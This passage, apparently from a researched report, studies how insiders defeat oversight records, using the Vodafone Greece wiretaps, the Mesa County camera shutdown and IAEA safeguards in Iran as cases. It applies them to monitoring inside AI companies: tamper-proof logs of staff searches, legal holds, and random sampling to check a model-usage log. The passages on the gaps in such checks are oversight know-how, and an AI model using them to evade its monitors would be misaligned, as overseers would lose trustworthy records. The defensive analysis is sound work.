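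Sharp also drew attention to himself with a ransom note and a press campaign, which an insider with another motive would not need. At his sentencing, he claimed the theft had been an "unsanctioned security drill" and that Ubiquiti's chief executive had kept him from fixing security problems. Judge Failla replied that it "was not up to Mr. Sharp to play God", according to Slashdot's *Ex-Ubiquiti Engineer Behind 'Breathtaking' Data Theft Gets 6-Year Prison Term*. Prosecutors blamed greed and a feeling of mistreatment, and Sharp had already admitted planning the attack for financial gain.

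His excuse was hard to believe because he had demanded $1.9 million. An engineer at an AI company might sincerely believe something similar, such as that storing users' conversations violates their privacy or that a monitor is delaying a valuable product. Others might want to hide an embarrassing mistake. Colleagues could sympathise with any of them, and a shorter retention period would be easy to defend as a privacy measure.

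Logs of model use can also be evidence about people who tamper with other systems. In a January 2026 indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that two contractors, after a government contractor dismissed them, used an AI tool to help delete databases and event logs. If the tool's provider keeps a record of users' requests, deleting the logs on the damaged system does not delete that record.

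## Phone taps without a record: Vodafone Greece, 2004–2005

Between August 2004 and March 2005, intruders tapped the phones of about a hundred people, including the Greek prime minister, Costas Karamanlis. They used a wiretapping function, meant for court-ordered police taps, in the telephone exchanges of Vodafone Greece, the country's largest mobile phone company. Vodafone did not have the separate system that should authorise and record each use of the function. It therefore lacked the most important record from the start, whereas Ubiquiti had logs until an administrator shortened the time it kept them. Nobody has established who the intruders were.

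The case is separate from a later Greek scandal over Predator, spyware that infects individual phones. That scandal surfaced in 2022, and an Athens court sentenced four people over it in February 2026, according to Amnesty International's *Convictions in ‘Predatorgate’ scandal offer rare accountability in abuse of surveillance technology* (2026).

### How a court-ordered tap works

Phone companies call this kind of tapping lawful interception. Police take a warrant to the phone company, where an employee enters the number in a management system, which keeps a record of the request. The system then instructs the exchange, the computer that connects calls, to copy the conversation to a line that the police use, without the callers noticing.

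*The Athens Affair*, a 2007 article by Prevelakis and Spinellis in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, explains that this arrangement produces two lists. The management system lists the taps requested, and the exchange lists the taps running. An auditor can compare them, and a running tap with no matching request is probably unauthorised.

Ericsson, the Swedish company that made Vodafone's exchanges, sold the management system as an optional extra, which Vodafone had not bought. The Intercept's *A Death in Athens* (2015) attributes this to Greek law, which did not yet provide for such taps. A decree setting out the procedure took effect only on 10 March 2005. But a software upgrade in early 2003 had already put the tapping function into the exchanges.

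The two companies disagreed about whether Vodafone knew about the function. Schneier's *Greek Wiretapping Scandal* reports Vodafone's claim that Ericsson never told Vodafone's top managers in Greece and gave the technical staff no special briefing. Bill Zikou, the head of Ericsson in Greece, testified that his company had informed Vodafone through its sales staff and manuals. Both accounts could be true, since Vodafone's managers may not have read the part of the manuals that described the function.

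### Seven months of taps

Most of these dates come from Prevelakis and Spinellis, who worked from parliamentary testimony and the regulator's findings:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2004 | Someone registers the first of 14 prepaid "shadow" phones |
| 4–10 August 2004 | Intruders install unauthorised software in three exchanges |
| 13 August 2004 | The Athens Olympics open |
| 27–29 October 2004 | Intruders install the software in a fourth exchange |
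| 24 January 2005 | An update to the software disrupts text messages |
| 4 March 2005 | Ericsson tells Vodafone about the software |
| 7 March 2005 | Vodafone's technicians isolate it |
| 8 March 2005 | Vodafone Greece's chief executive, Giorgos Koronias, orders its removal |
| 10 March 2005 | Koronias informs the government |
| 2 February 2006 | The government informs the public |

The software sent a copy of each tapped call to the shadow phones. It also hid the taps from Vodafone's staff and suppressed the usual logs. The Independent's *Vodafone fined £50m for wiretaps* reported 106 targets. They included the ministers of defence and foreign affairs, senior military officers, journalists and human rights activists. Investigators never found any recordings, so nobody knows how many calls the intruders listened to.

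They gave themselves away by accident when their January update stopped text messages from another phone company from arriving. The exchange automatically reported the failure, and Vodafone asked Ericsson to find the cause. Ericsson's engineers searched the exchange's regular backups of its programs and data. There they found a list of phone numbers, and then the software itself, equivalent to about 6,500 lines of code. The search took more than five weeks.

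Neither the failure report nor the copies existed for security purposes. In *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin concluded that everyone who designs or runs a system should pay attention to logging, not just security staff. Prevelakis and Spinellis argue that the two companies had all the information they needed to find the taps much earlier. Call records, for instance, might have shown that the shadow phones were active at the same times as the phones of certain officials. Phone companies already search such records for patterns, but to learn about their customers. The opportunity is easier to see in hindsight, because an analyst would have had to think of looking for that pattern.

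### An insider, a foreign service, or both

Writing the software required rare knowledge of Ericsson's exchanges. That knowledge was available in Athens, because a local company, Intracom Telecom, had done much of Ericsson's programming for these exchanges over the previous 15 years. One of the four exchanges stood on Intracom's main campus. These facts make inside knowledge likely, but many present and former employees could have had it.

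According to Neos Kosmos, a 2006 report by ADAE, Greece's communications privacy regulator, called the participation of Vodafone insiders "absolutely necessary" in certain phases of the operation. *Vodafone's 'tappers' named* (Smith, 2006) reported that ADAE had accused five senior Vodafone technicians of installing the software and had also implicated an Ericsson technician. Vodafone declined to comment. These are the regulator's allegations, and none of the six technicians is publicly known to have been convicted.

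Prevelakis and Spinellis, writing a year later, found no conclusive evidence of help from inside Vodafone. They thought the intruders could have done everything remotely. According to a state report they cite, the last person to access the exchange before the text messages failed had a visitor's badge. The badge doesn't rule out an insider, since a contractor with permission to visit is also an insider.

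Much of the speculation concerns Costas Tsalikidis, who was in charge of network planning at Vodafone. His mother found him dead at home on 9 March 2005, the day after Koronias ordered the removal. His job included accepting new software from Ericsson, so he was well placed to help the intruders or to discover them. His family's lawyer believed he had discovered them. In *Case of Tsalikidis and Others v. Greece* (2017), the judges of the European Court of Human Rights noted that press reports had linked his death to the taps without establishing that he was involved. They ruled that Greece had not investigated the death adequately and that suicide was only one possible explanation. Greece had to pay his relatives €50,000 in damages, according to Fox Business' *European court rules against Greece over wiretap death*. A new Greek inquiry began the same month as the ruling, and The Press Project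 reported its outcome under the headline *Tsalikidis doubtful suicide has been deemed a murder*. Even if he was murdered, that would not show what he knew about the taps.

Other evidence points to US intelligence. In February 2015 a Greek investigator issued an arrest warrant for a former employee of the US embassy in Athens. Greek Reporter's *Warrant Issued for Former US Embassy Employee on Greek Wiretapping Scandal* (2015) said he allegedly bought four mobile phones in Piraeus in June 2004, and that three of them served as shadow phones. The Intercept identified him as William Basil, a CIA officer, and reported that investigators had also traced a SIM card from one of the shadow phones to a phone registered to the embassy.

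The Intercept's fuller account relies partly on unnamed officials. One of them, a former US intelligence official, said that the National Security Agency (NSA) had installed the taps with the Greek government's approval, to protect the Olympics, and had secretly turned them back on afterwards. The dates are consistent with this claim. ADAE found that someone removed part of the software on 28 September 2004, just after the Paralympics, and that new software appeared within a week. An NSA document leaked by Edward Snowden also refers to hacking "Greek communications providers" to prepare for the Games, although the phrase does not identify Vodafone. The CIA and the NSA declined to comment. One of the tapped phones belonged to a US embassy employee, which counts slightly against the claim, but an intelligence agency could have had its own reasons for tapping it.

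A foreign service could also have recruited an insider. The Intercept suggests that a helper at Vodafone, if there was one, might have believed that the Greek government had approved the taps and that they would protect the country from terrorists. This is speculation, but a company would struggle to spot such an insider, because a person who thinks the request is official has no grievance and may see no reason to act furtively.

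In October 2016 a prosecutor proposed that Basil stand trial for spying, according to Statewatch's *Prosecutor wants US suspect to face trial for wiretapping*. Greek Reporter wrote that the proposal covered four people and that the same inquiry had examined an alleged plot to assassinate Karamanlis. No verdict is publicly known, so the case against Basil remains an allegation.

### What Vodafone lost after the discovery

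Koronias said he had the software removed because "the company had to react immediately". That was reasonable, since strangers could hear the prime minister's calls while it ran, but he gave the order before the police knew about the taps. Prevelakis and Spinellis think isolating the software almost certainly warned the intruders, who could then switch off the shadow phones before anyone located them. The head of Greece's intelligence service later complained that "our hands were tied".

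The intruders may have been warned even earlier. In Prevelakis and Spinellis's timeline, the shadow phones made no further calls from 4 March, the day Ericsson reported its finding to Vodafone and three days before the technicians isolated the software. That could be a coincidence, or somebody who knew about the finding could have told them.

Routine operations also destroyed evidence. The exchanges kept command logs for only five days because Vodafone wanted the disk space for billing data. Unlike at Ubiquiti, there is no sign that anyone chose this period to hide something. In July 2005, Vodafone upgraded two of the three servers that its staff used to reach the exchange management system. The upgrade erased the access logs, and the company had kept no backups, contrary to its own policy.

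Prevelakis and Spinellis report that Vodafone also destroyed the visitor books for one exchange that month, because it kept such books for six months. The books covered the day in January when the text messages failed. When Vodafone destroyed them, it had known about the software for about four months, and investigations were under way. Someone needed to impose a legal hold, which suspends the routine destruction of records, but evidently nobody did so for the books.

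Carelessness would have left the same gaps, so none of this proves a cover-up. That is a good reason for a company to save everything as soon as it discovers tampering, if only to protect its honest employees from suspicion.

The authorities could have done more as well. Police interviewed employees and relied on what Vodafone gave them, but did not seize the equipment, apparently because they worried about disrupting the phone network. Koronias had taken the matter to the prime minister's office and the minister of public order, not directly to ADAE, the regulator. ADAE had the power to inspect a phone company's equipment and archives, but it had existed only since 2003 and had 28 employees at the end of 2005, according to its *Annual Report 2006*.

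### Visitor books and access logs belong together

An access log can show that a particular account changed an exchange at a particular minute, but not who was using the account, since people share passwords and intruders steal them. A visitor book shows who was in the building but not what they did there. Together, the two records might have reduced the suspects to a handful of people. They would have been especially useful for 24 January, when the failed text messages gave investigators an exact time. If the book had shown no visitors, the case for a remote intrusion or for someone on the regular staff would have been stronger.

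Investigators had a partial substitute in Intracom's own gate records, because visitors to the exchange on Intracom's campus had to pass through that gate. Intracom's employees were among the people with the right expertise, but they were already inside the gate, so the records did not show whether any of them had gone to the exchange.

An AI company could easily make the same mistake. Its security engineers would probably think to save the server logs, but a building manager or an outside data-centre operator holds the door records and camera footage and deletes them on a different schedule. A plan for responding to tampering therefore has to list the physical records, who holds them and how long they are kept, and give someone the authority to stop their deletion on the first day. The company should also copy the altered settings before it corrects them. Copying them usually need not delay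 the repair for long, and a company that has lost a safety classifier can pause the affected service in the meantime. Pausing service is harder for a phone network because it carries emergency calls.

### Who paid for it

ADAE fined Vodafone €76 million in December 2006, partly for failing to protect its network. EDRi's *Wiretapping scandal in Greece ends with record fine* also lists obstructing ADAE's investigation and failing to report the software among the grounds. Vodafone called the decision "illegal, unfair and baseless" (Middleton 2006, *Vodafone Greece fined Eur76m over tapping scandal*). It planned to challenge the fine at the Council of State, Greece's highest administrative court, so it may have ended up paying a different amount. The telecoms regulator fined Vodafone another €19.1 million in October 2007 for breaching privacy rules (Belic 2007, *Vodafone Hellas fined over tapping*).

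Prevelakis and Spinellis object to this approach, arguing that making the phone company a scapegoat encourages others to hide incidents. They think the industry would learn more from a system like the one for aviation safety, where national and international agencies monitor companies closely. They have a point about fines for being attacked, since a company that expects one has a reason not to look hard for tampering. Their argument is weaker against fines for obstruction or failing to report, which a company can avoid by coming forward.

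### An oversight function without its record

Vodafone ordered the missing management system in October 2005. Having it earlier might not have exposed the taps. The intruders' software also suppressed the exchange's own records, so an auditor who compared them with the management system's records might have found nothing wrong. The system's absence probably did more harm by leaving Vodafone without staff who knew how the tapping function worked and were responsible for checking its use, which any company that carries out court-ordered taps needs. The top managers said they didn't know that the exchanges had this powerful function.

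In *A Phone Exchange Rootkit*, Spinellis, who co-wrote the IEEE Spectrum article, cites security researcher Matt Blaze's view that built-in interception functions become inviting targets. The Athens intruders still had to write difficult software, but they could use tapping equipment that was already in place.

Vodafone's parent company disclosed in 2014 that a small number of countries demand direct access to its network, "bypassing any form of operational control" by the company, according to CDRinfo's *Vodafone Says Its Network Is Tapped* (2014). In those countries, the company cannot log the taps and has no list of requests to compare them with, so any checking has to be done by someone else.

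Matching each tap to its warrant is a better check than counting taps, because a hundred extra taps would not stand out in a yearly total. Deutsche Telekom's *Greece* reports 7,058 intercepted lines in 2025 for its Greek phone companies, OTE and Cosmote, up from 7,026 the year before.

AI companies give their own staff comparable powers for legitimate reasons. Reviewers read flagged conversations, and an engineer investigating misuse may need to search conversation logs for a particular account. An insider could use the same tools to read a journalist's or a competitor's conversations with a chatbot. Each search therefore needs its own entry in a separate log that the searchers cannot alter, and someone has to match the entries to approved investigations. This is easiest to arrange before a company first switches on such a tool, because it can still delay the launch until the log works.

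## Cameras turned off in an election office: Mesa County, 2021

In May 2021, Tina Peters, the clerk of Mesa County, Colorado, ordered the election office's cameras turned off before a software update to the voting system. She brought in an outsider under a false name. The office's door records survived, but the outsider's badge carried another man's name, and the cameras that would have shown who was using it were off. Images and passwords from the voting system later appeared online.

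### The update and the man with the borrowed badge

In Colorado, an elected clerk runs each county's elections under rules set by the secretary of state, a statewide official. Every two years or so, state employees and the supplier, Dominion Voting Systems, visit each county to install certified software, a process they call a "trusted build". They do it in person because the voting computers are not connected to the internet.

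The fullest accounts are *People v. Peters* (Tow, 2026), the Colorado Court of Appeals' opinion, and the indictment by the Mesa County Grand Jury (2022). In April 2021 the county asked to let members of the public watch the update. Jessi Romero, who managed voting systems for the state, refused, partly for security reasons. He pointed out that cameras would record the installation and suggested showing people the video afterwards.

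On 23 April Peters met Douglas Frank, who gave a presentation alleging fraud in the 2020 election. Frank and Sandra Brown, one of Peters's managers, both said opening the voting machines would be illegal. Peters invited Frank to attend the update and carry out an "audit", and he offered to send a team.

Peters then told her staff that a man named Gerald Wood, who never worked for the county, was a new administrative assistant. Wood passed a background check and collected an access badge on 19 May, but had to hand it back the same day. On 17 May, Peters's deputy, Belinda Knisley, had asked for the cameras to be turned off, and they were off by that evening. The Colorado Sun (2022) reported that she asked for them to stay off until 1 August.

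On Sunday 23 May, someone used Wood's badge to enter the secure offices, alongside people using Peters's and Brown's badges. According to the trial evidence, the person with Wood's badge was Conan Hayes, an associate of Frank's, who copied the election server. When the update began on 25 May, Peters introduced Hayes to the state's installer, Danny Casias, as Wood. Hayes made another copy afterwards, which Peters later shipped to him. She also secretly filmed the update on her phone.

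Nobody outside the office seems to have noticed anything until early August, when state employees learned that the images and passwords were online. The state ordered an inspection on 9 August. Three days later it prohibited the county from using the equipment because, without a reliable record of who had done what, it could not confirm that nobody had accessed certain settings after the update. It did not have to find altered software to make this decision. KPBS (2022) reported that the county had to replace the machines. In October a judge barred Peters from any role in the November election, and the state's Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal, according to The Colorado Sun (2021).

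### An order from the person in charge

Nickolas Sharp had to hide his changes to Ubiquiti's logs from his employer, but Peters only had to give an instruction to have the cameras turned off. She was responsible for the security of the election office, and under state rules her written authorisation determined who could see certain election records. Her deputy passed the instruction on, and the county's IT department carried it out. The IT employee who handled the cameras later testified that he could not remember the clerk's office making such a request before. The request came from the right office, though, and there are ordinary reasons to turn off a camera.

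The order may not have broken a specific rule. Colorado then required video recording only in the weeks around an election, and Mesa County left its cameras on all year by custom. No charge in the indictment concerns the cameras alone. The appeal judges treated the order as part of the "overwhelming" evidence that Peters knew her conduct was illegal, but the IT employee could not have recognized it as such in May without knowing what she planned to do while the cameras were off.

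Two-person control would have helped only if the second person could refuse. Knisley reported to Peters. The IT department didn't, but it probably had no reason to know that Romero had told the election staff the update would take place "under camera". A better rule would stop anyone in the office, including its head, from turning off the cameras without approval from someone outside it who knows what they are for. Company executives can give the same kind of order, and staff are especially unlikely to challenge the most senior person, so a similar rule at a company shouldn't exempt that person.

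The state had its own safeguard, but it depended on what Peters's office reported. Romero had warned all the counties that his staff would leave if they found unauthorised people in the room, and Casias testified that he would not have done the update if he had known an unauthorised person was present. But the name he had been given matched a real badge and a real background check. Casias could have asked to see that the cameras were recording before he started, which would have taken a minute and would not have required him to suspect anyone.

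Peters's plan left records wherever it involved other departments. Human resources had the request for Wood's badge, IT had set up his computer account, and the door system had logged the badge. These records at first wrongly pointed to Wood, who came under criminal investigation, and the grand jury had to hear evidence that he had been elsewhere on both days. Camera footage would have cleared him almost immediately.

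The subordinates were also prosecuted. The grand jury charged Knisley on six counts, mostly for helping to deceive other officials. She and Brown later pleaded guilty to some offences and testified against Peters. Brown had warned at the April meeting that opening the machines would be illegal, but she sent Romero the email naming Wood as a member of staff.

### Peters's justification

Peters said she was preserving evidence of suspected election fraud. A federal law requires election officials to keep records of federal elections for 22 months, and she maintained that the update would destroy some of them. In a court filing in September 2021, she acknowledged authorising a consultant to copy the hard drive. On appeal, she argued that the jury should have heard about her motive. She also claimed immunity from state prosecution, arguing that she was carrying out a federal duty.

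The Court of Appeals rejected all of these arguments. Judge Tow, writing for three judges, pointed out that Brown had backed up the election records several times before the update and that Hayes had already copied the server. Prosecutors had not charged Peters over either act. She had therefore fulfilled her duty to preserve the records before she passed Hayes off to Casias as Wood. The judges also held that a duty to "retain and preserve" records is not a duty to investigate fraud, and that the law didn't allow her to deceive other officials to investigate. Immunity covers at most federal officers, their agents and people acting under a federal court order, and Peters was none of these.

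A full copy could have been useful. According to the indictment, the routine backups did not include an image of the hard drive, so they may have left out system files that an investigator would want. But Peters could have asked the state or a court for a supervised copy, and wanting a full copy doesn't explain why a false name was used or why the cameras were turned off. Anyone who wants to use a copied hard drive as evidence has to show who copied it and that nobody altered it afterward, and the camera footage would have helped to show this.

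The update also could not affect the paper ballots, which were the best evidence about the 2020 count. Colorado keeps ballots for 25 months, so those from that November were due to stay in storage until December 2022. Peters's supporters published reports claiming that the copied data showed manipulation. The county's district attorney, Dan Rubinstein, investigated the main claim and concluded in May 2022 that an election employee's actions had caused the supposed anomalies.

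### Verdict, pardon and commutation

In August 2024 a Mesa County jury convicted Peters on seven of ten charges. Three were for attempting to influence public servants by deceit, namely Romero, Casias and David Underwood, the county IT employee who set up Wood's account. One was for conspiracy to commit criminal impersonation, and the other three were misdemeanours: official misconduct, violation of duty and failure to comply with the secretary of state's requirements. The jury acquitted her of identity theft, criminal impersonation and a second conspiracy charge.

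That October the trial judge, Matthew Barrett, sentenced her to six months in jail followed by eight years and three months in prison, a total that Denver7 rounds to nine years.

Three questions about the case were then open, and by late 2026 the position was as follows:

| Question | What happened |
|---|---|
| Did President Trump's pardon of 5 December 2025 free her? | No. The Court of Appeals ruled on 2 April 2026 that a president can pardon only federal offences, and found no record of any president pardoning a state one |
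| Do the convictions stand? | Yes. The same ruling upheld all seven |
| Does the sentence stand? | No. The court ordered a new sentencing, and the governor then commuted the sentence |

The judges overturned the sentence because Barrett had partly punished Peters for what she said about the 2020 election. He had called her a "charlatan" and described her words as damaging. The judges wrote that her offence was "her deceitful actions in her attempt to gather evidence" of fraud, not her belief that it had occurred.

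The court refused to reconsider, and her lawyer said she would appeal to the Colorado Supreme Court (Wilson, 2026, *Tina Peters plans appeal to Colorado Supreme Court, lawyer says*). Before that court dealt with her case, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, shortened her sentence, and she left prison on 1 June 2026. Riccardi (2026), in *Colorado elections clerk released from prison after governor commutes sentence*, attributes the decision to pressure from Trump. Polis had said he would act if she expressed regret. Shortly after her release, she repeated on Steve Bannon's programme that voting machines had cheated Trump in 2020.

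A month later Polis, citing confidentiality, dismissed two members of his clemency advisory board who had spoken publicly about the case (Hesse, 2026, *Jared Polis fires clemency advisory officials who spoke out against Peters commutation*). Peters is on parole, and according to Slevin (2026, *Nothing in Tina Peters’ parole stops her from working in elections again*), its terms do not stop her from working in elections again.

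By 23 September the Colorado Supreme Court had turned Peters away, according to Cohen's *Top GOP election official emailed with anti-voting activists*. In late October, News Facts Network's *Tina Peters Seeks Supreme Court Review of Colorado Election Convictions* (2026) reported that she was preparing to ask the US Supreme Court to take the case. A commutation shortens a sentence without cancelling the conviction, so she still has a reason to appeal.

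### What Colorado changed in 2022

Governor Polis signed Senate Bill 22-153, on internal election security, in June 2022. It requires counties to keep voting equipment under constant video surveillance, behind doors that open with key cards. Mesa County already had cameras and badges and customarily kept both in use. Because the law now requires this, an employee has much stronger grounds to refuse a clerk who wants the cameras off. The county still controls the cameras, however, whereas nuclear inspectors use their own.

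The law also bans copying a voting system's hard drive without the secretary of state's written permission. It made tampering with voting equipment a felony instead of a misdemeanour, normally punishable by one to three years in prison. Unauthorised access, helping someone else get it, and knowingly publishing voting-system passwords are now felonies of the same class.

These penalties are lower than the ones Peters already faced, because attempting to influence a public servant was a more serious class of felony. The new law mainly changes what prosecutors have to prove. They built the case against Peters largely on lies told to particular officials. Under the new law, they could charge the access and copying directly, even if a clerk had been open about them with her staff.

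The law leaves the state with a lot of power over the machines, and the state has made mistakes too. In October 2024 the secretary of state's office admitted that a spreadsheet on its website had contained voting-system passwords in hidden tabs. Denver's district attorney brought no charges, because there was no evidence that anyone had published them knowingly.

### Checking the count from paper

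Cameras and badges protect the machines, but voters also need a way to check the result if that protection fails. In Colorado, which votes on paper, a scanner records how it read each ballot, and people can later compare that record with the paper ballot. In 2017 Colorado became the first state to do this comparison statewide in a risk-limiting audit, a hand check of randomly chosen ballots. The "risk limit" is the largest chance that the audit will confirm a wrong result.

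Each county first sends the state its scanner records and a cryptographic hash of them. State officials then roll ten-sided dice in public to produce a 20-digit number, which a program uses to select the ballots to check. Because the county submits its records before the roll, it cannot know which ballots will be selected. Teams from both main parties then take those ballots out of storage and read them by eye.

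Suppose a county counts 10,000 ballots and the scanners report 5,500 votes for Alice and 4,500 for Bob. Each time a scanner misreads a vote for Bob as one for Alice, it adds two votes to her lead. Her reported lead is 1,000, so if she did not win, the scanners must have misread at least 500 ballots, or 5% of the total.

If 5% of the ballots are wrong, a single random draw has a 95% chance of missing them all. If the auditors return each ballot before drawing the next, two draws have a 0.95 × 0.95 chance, and *n* draws have a 0.95ⁿ chance. With a risk limit of 5%, they need 59 draws, the smallest *n* for which 0.95ⁿ is no more than 0.05 (0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.048). If all 59 ballots match their records, the audit can stop.

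A closer contest needs a larger sample, because fewer misread ballots could change the winner:

| Alice's lead, out of 10,000 ballots | Fewest misread ballots if she did not win | Ballots to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 (5%) | 59 |
| 200 | 100 (1%) | 299 |
| 20 | 10 (0.1%) | 2,995 |

The total number of ballots hardly affects how many need to be checked. With a million ballots and the same 10% lead, 59 would still be enough. Real audits use a slightly more cautious formula that tolerates a few discrepancies. If the teams find too many discrepancies, they keep drawing ballots and may end up counting all of them by hand.

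None of this relies on the scanner, its software or the clerk's assurance that they work. Even if someone had altered Mesa County's machines in May 2021, an audit of the next election would have had a high chance of catching any change large enough to reverse a result. The audit does rely on the paper ballots, which the clerk's office stores, so cameras, seals and staff from both parties are still necessary. It also can't detect a copied server or a published password.

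An AI company's closest independent equivalent to paper ballots may be the copies that business customers keep of their own exchanges with the model. The company's own log is more like the scanner's record, because the system under scrutiny produces it. An auditor could pick some of the customers' copies at random and look for them in the log. If someone had left 5% of those exchanges out of the log, a sample of 59 would probably reveal it. But if someone had deleted one exchange out of 10,000, the same sample would have only about a 0.6% chance of including it, and a customer who was misusing the model would be unlikely to volunteer a copy. Sampling works for elections because changing the winner usually takes many wrong ballots, whereas a single exchange about a dangerous pathogen could matter a great deal.

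## Seals and cameras in nuclear inspection

Mesa County controlled the cameras in its own election office, so its clerk could have them turned off. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, brings its own cameras and seals to the plants it inspects. But the plants belong to the inspected country or its companies, whose staff can reach the equipment at any hour, while inspectors may be away for months. These staff are all insiders, and their own government may be giving the orders. The agency cannot keep them out, so it needs equipment that shows whether anyone has tampered with it.

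Iran had 27 of the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras removed in June 2022, and it has kept inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites since June 2025. Iran was known to be responsible in both cases, but nobody ever found out who sabotaged a Belgian reactor's turbine in August 2014.

### Measuring the material and watching it

Countries that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) without nuclear weapons promise not to build any and accept inspections, called safeguards, to check that they keep that promise. Inspectors look mainly for diversion, the taking of nuclear material out of civilian use, for instance to make a bomb. According to Nuclear Engineering International, their basic method is accountancy, in which the country declares what material it has and inspectors measure it for themselves.

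Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between inspectors' visits. Suppose inspectors measure the uranium in 50 drums, lock the drums in a storeroom and seal the door. If the seal is intact three months later and the camera shows nobody getting in another way, they can rely on the old measurements. A broken seal means they have to measure again, but it doesn't prove that uranium is missing, since someone may have broken it by accident. ESARDA (2021), the European association for safeguards research, interprets the legal provisions in the same way, giving seals and cameras the auxiliary role of registering anomalies while inspectors are away.

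Seals and cameras save inspectors a great deal of measuring. The IAEA has a core group of about 275 inspectors for more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, and in 2021 they verified about 27,900 seals.

Traditional seals are metal, numbered and used only once. Inspectors send them back to the agency, where staff check that each seal is the original and that nobody has tampered with it. According to the IAEA's *Equipment Used in Safeguards*, each fibre-optic seal has a unique pattern, which inspectors photograph when they install the seal and compare with a new picture on every later visit. Electronic seals record when someone opens them. The cameras sit in sealed housings and encrypt and digitally sign their pictures so that the agency can detect any alteration. Some send their pictures to the agency immediately, and others store them until inspectors arrive.

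Someone then has to compare the pictures with the operator's declared activities. If a crane moves over the fuel pond on a day when the operator declared no work, inspectors will want to know why. Matching phone taps to warrants is the same kind of check.

Seals and cameras are meant to preserve what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record since the last measurement that lets the IAEA keep vouching for that measurement. Georgia Tech describes it as "a chain of verification over time". Once the chain breaks, the old measurement is valid only for the day inspectors took it. They can start a new chain by measuring everything again, which the IAEA Bulletin called "very costly and time-consuming" in the 1970s, but they need the host country to let them in. North Korea expelled the agency's inspectors in 2009, and outsiders have since had to rely on satellite images, airborne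 particles and seismic data.

### Iran removes the cameras

Under the JCPOA, a 2015 agreement with world powers, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and more monitoring than its basic safeguards agreement required. The extra monitoring included cameras in places such as the workshops that made parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges.

Iran stopped the additional measures in February 2021, nearly three years after the United States had left the deal. Iran and the IAEA then reached a compromise, set out in the agency's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022). The cameras would keep recording, and inspectors would service them every three months, but the recordings would stay in Iran under seal. The agency hoped to use them to restore continuity of knowledge if Iran returned to the deal.

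In June 2021 an incident at a workshop in Karaj damaged some of the equipment and destroyed data, leaving a gap in the record. Iran did not allow replacement cameras there until December, and the agency could not rule out that the workshop had made something in the meantime. According to Crisis Group, Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, had told its board of governors that confidence in its continuity of knowledge was declining.

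On 8 June 2022 the board criticised Iran over traces of uranium at three undeclared sites. The New Arab's *Iran to remove 27 nuclear surveillance cameras* reported that 30 members voted in favour and only Russia and China against. Iran told the agency in a letter that day that it would remove the equipment that went beyond its basic agreement, including 27 cameras. The next day, inspectors themselves took down the cameras at a research centre in Tehran and two workshops in Isfahan, and stored them there with their recordings under the agency's seals. World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras* reported that about 40 other cameras stayed in place because the basic agreement covered them.

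So the agency learned of the removal at once, but from a letter, not from a broken seal or an alarm. The safeguards may still have encouraged Iran to disclose it. Inspectors would have noticed a missing camera by the next service visit, so Iran had little to gain by removing one secretly.

The loss was greater for some questions than for others:

| What the agency wanted to know | Position after the removal |
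|---|---|
| What Iran's workshops had made since February 2021 | The sealed recordings could help, apart from the lost Karaj data, but only if Iran released them |
| What the workshops made after the cameras came down | Unknown |
| How much enriched uranium was at declared plants | Inspectors could still measure it |
| Whether Iran's declarations under a revived deal would be complete | Possibly checkable if the cameras returned within three to four weeks; after that, only with much stricter measures |

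Grossi warned of a possible "fatal blow" to the deal (Gambrell, *Iran Pulls U.N. Nuke Cameras in Possible "Fatal Blow" to Deal*, 2022). The three to four weeks passed without an agreement.

The difference between the second and third rows explains why the lost recordings mattered so much. Inspectors who lose track of a store of uranium can weigh it later, but they cannot count centrifuges that a workshop may have made and sent somewhere else. In 2026 the agency still could not give any figure for Iran's centrifuges, which it attributed to having had no access to the workshops for verification since February 2021.

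### No access to the bombed sites

The present standoff is more serious because it extends to the uranium itself. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) gives most of these dates up to June 2026:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | The board finds Iran in non-compliance over undeclared nuclear material and activities |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel, joined by the United States, attacks Iranian nuclear sites; inspections stop |
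| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signs a law suspending cooperation with the agency |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the agency agree in Cairo on how to resume inspections |
| 20 November 2025 | The board passes another resolution; Iran declares the Cairo agreement terminated |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attack again; inspections stop again |
| 1–3 June 2026 | Inspectors visit the Bushehr nuclear power plant |
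| 9 September 2026 | The board votes to report Iran to the UN Security Council |

Inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025, as Grossi told the board that month (IAEA, 2025). They had much less access a year later, inspecting only Bushehr in the quarter before the board's November 2026 meeting, according to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

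The agency estimates that in June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% used in weapons. It counts roughly 25 kg of uranium-235, the part that sustains a chain reaction, as enough for one bomb. At 60% enrichment, the stockpile would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. The agency believes more than 200 kg of the stockpile is still at one site, but it has not been able to check.

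Satellite images are a poor substitute for inspection. In February 2026 the agency saw regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of this uranium. The images couldn't show what the vehicles were carrying, so the agency asked to visit. Iran replied that the complex had been "subjected to illegal military attacks" and did not let inspectors in.

Iran also has an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen, so the agency has never had continuity of knowledge there. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to inspect it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential report in which the agency admits that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

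### Detecting a breach and responding to it

Seals, cameras and inspectors can show that something has changed, but the International Atomic Energy Agency has no power to force entry to a building, and the 35 governments on its board have their own alliances.

The board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council 15 months after finding it non-compliant. The agency's statute requires that report. France, Germany, Britain and the United States said the board had postponed it to give Iran more chances to cooperate, in a joint statement published by the UK government, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, judged concrete action unlikely because Russia and China can veto it.

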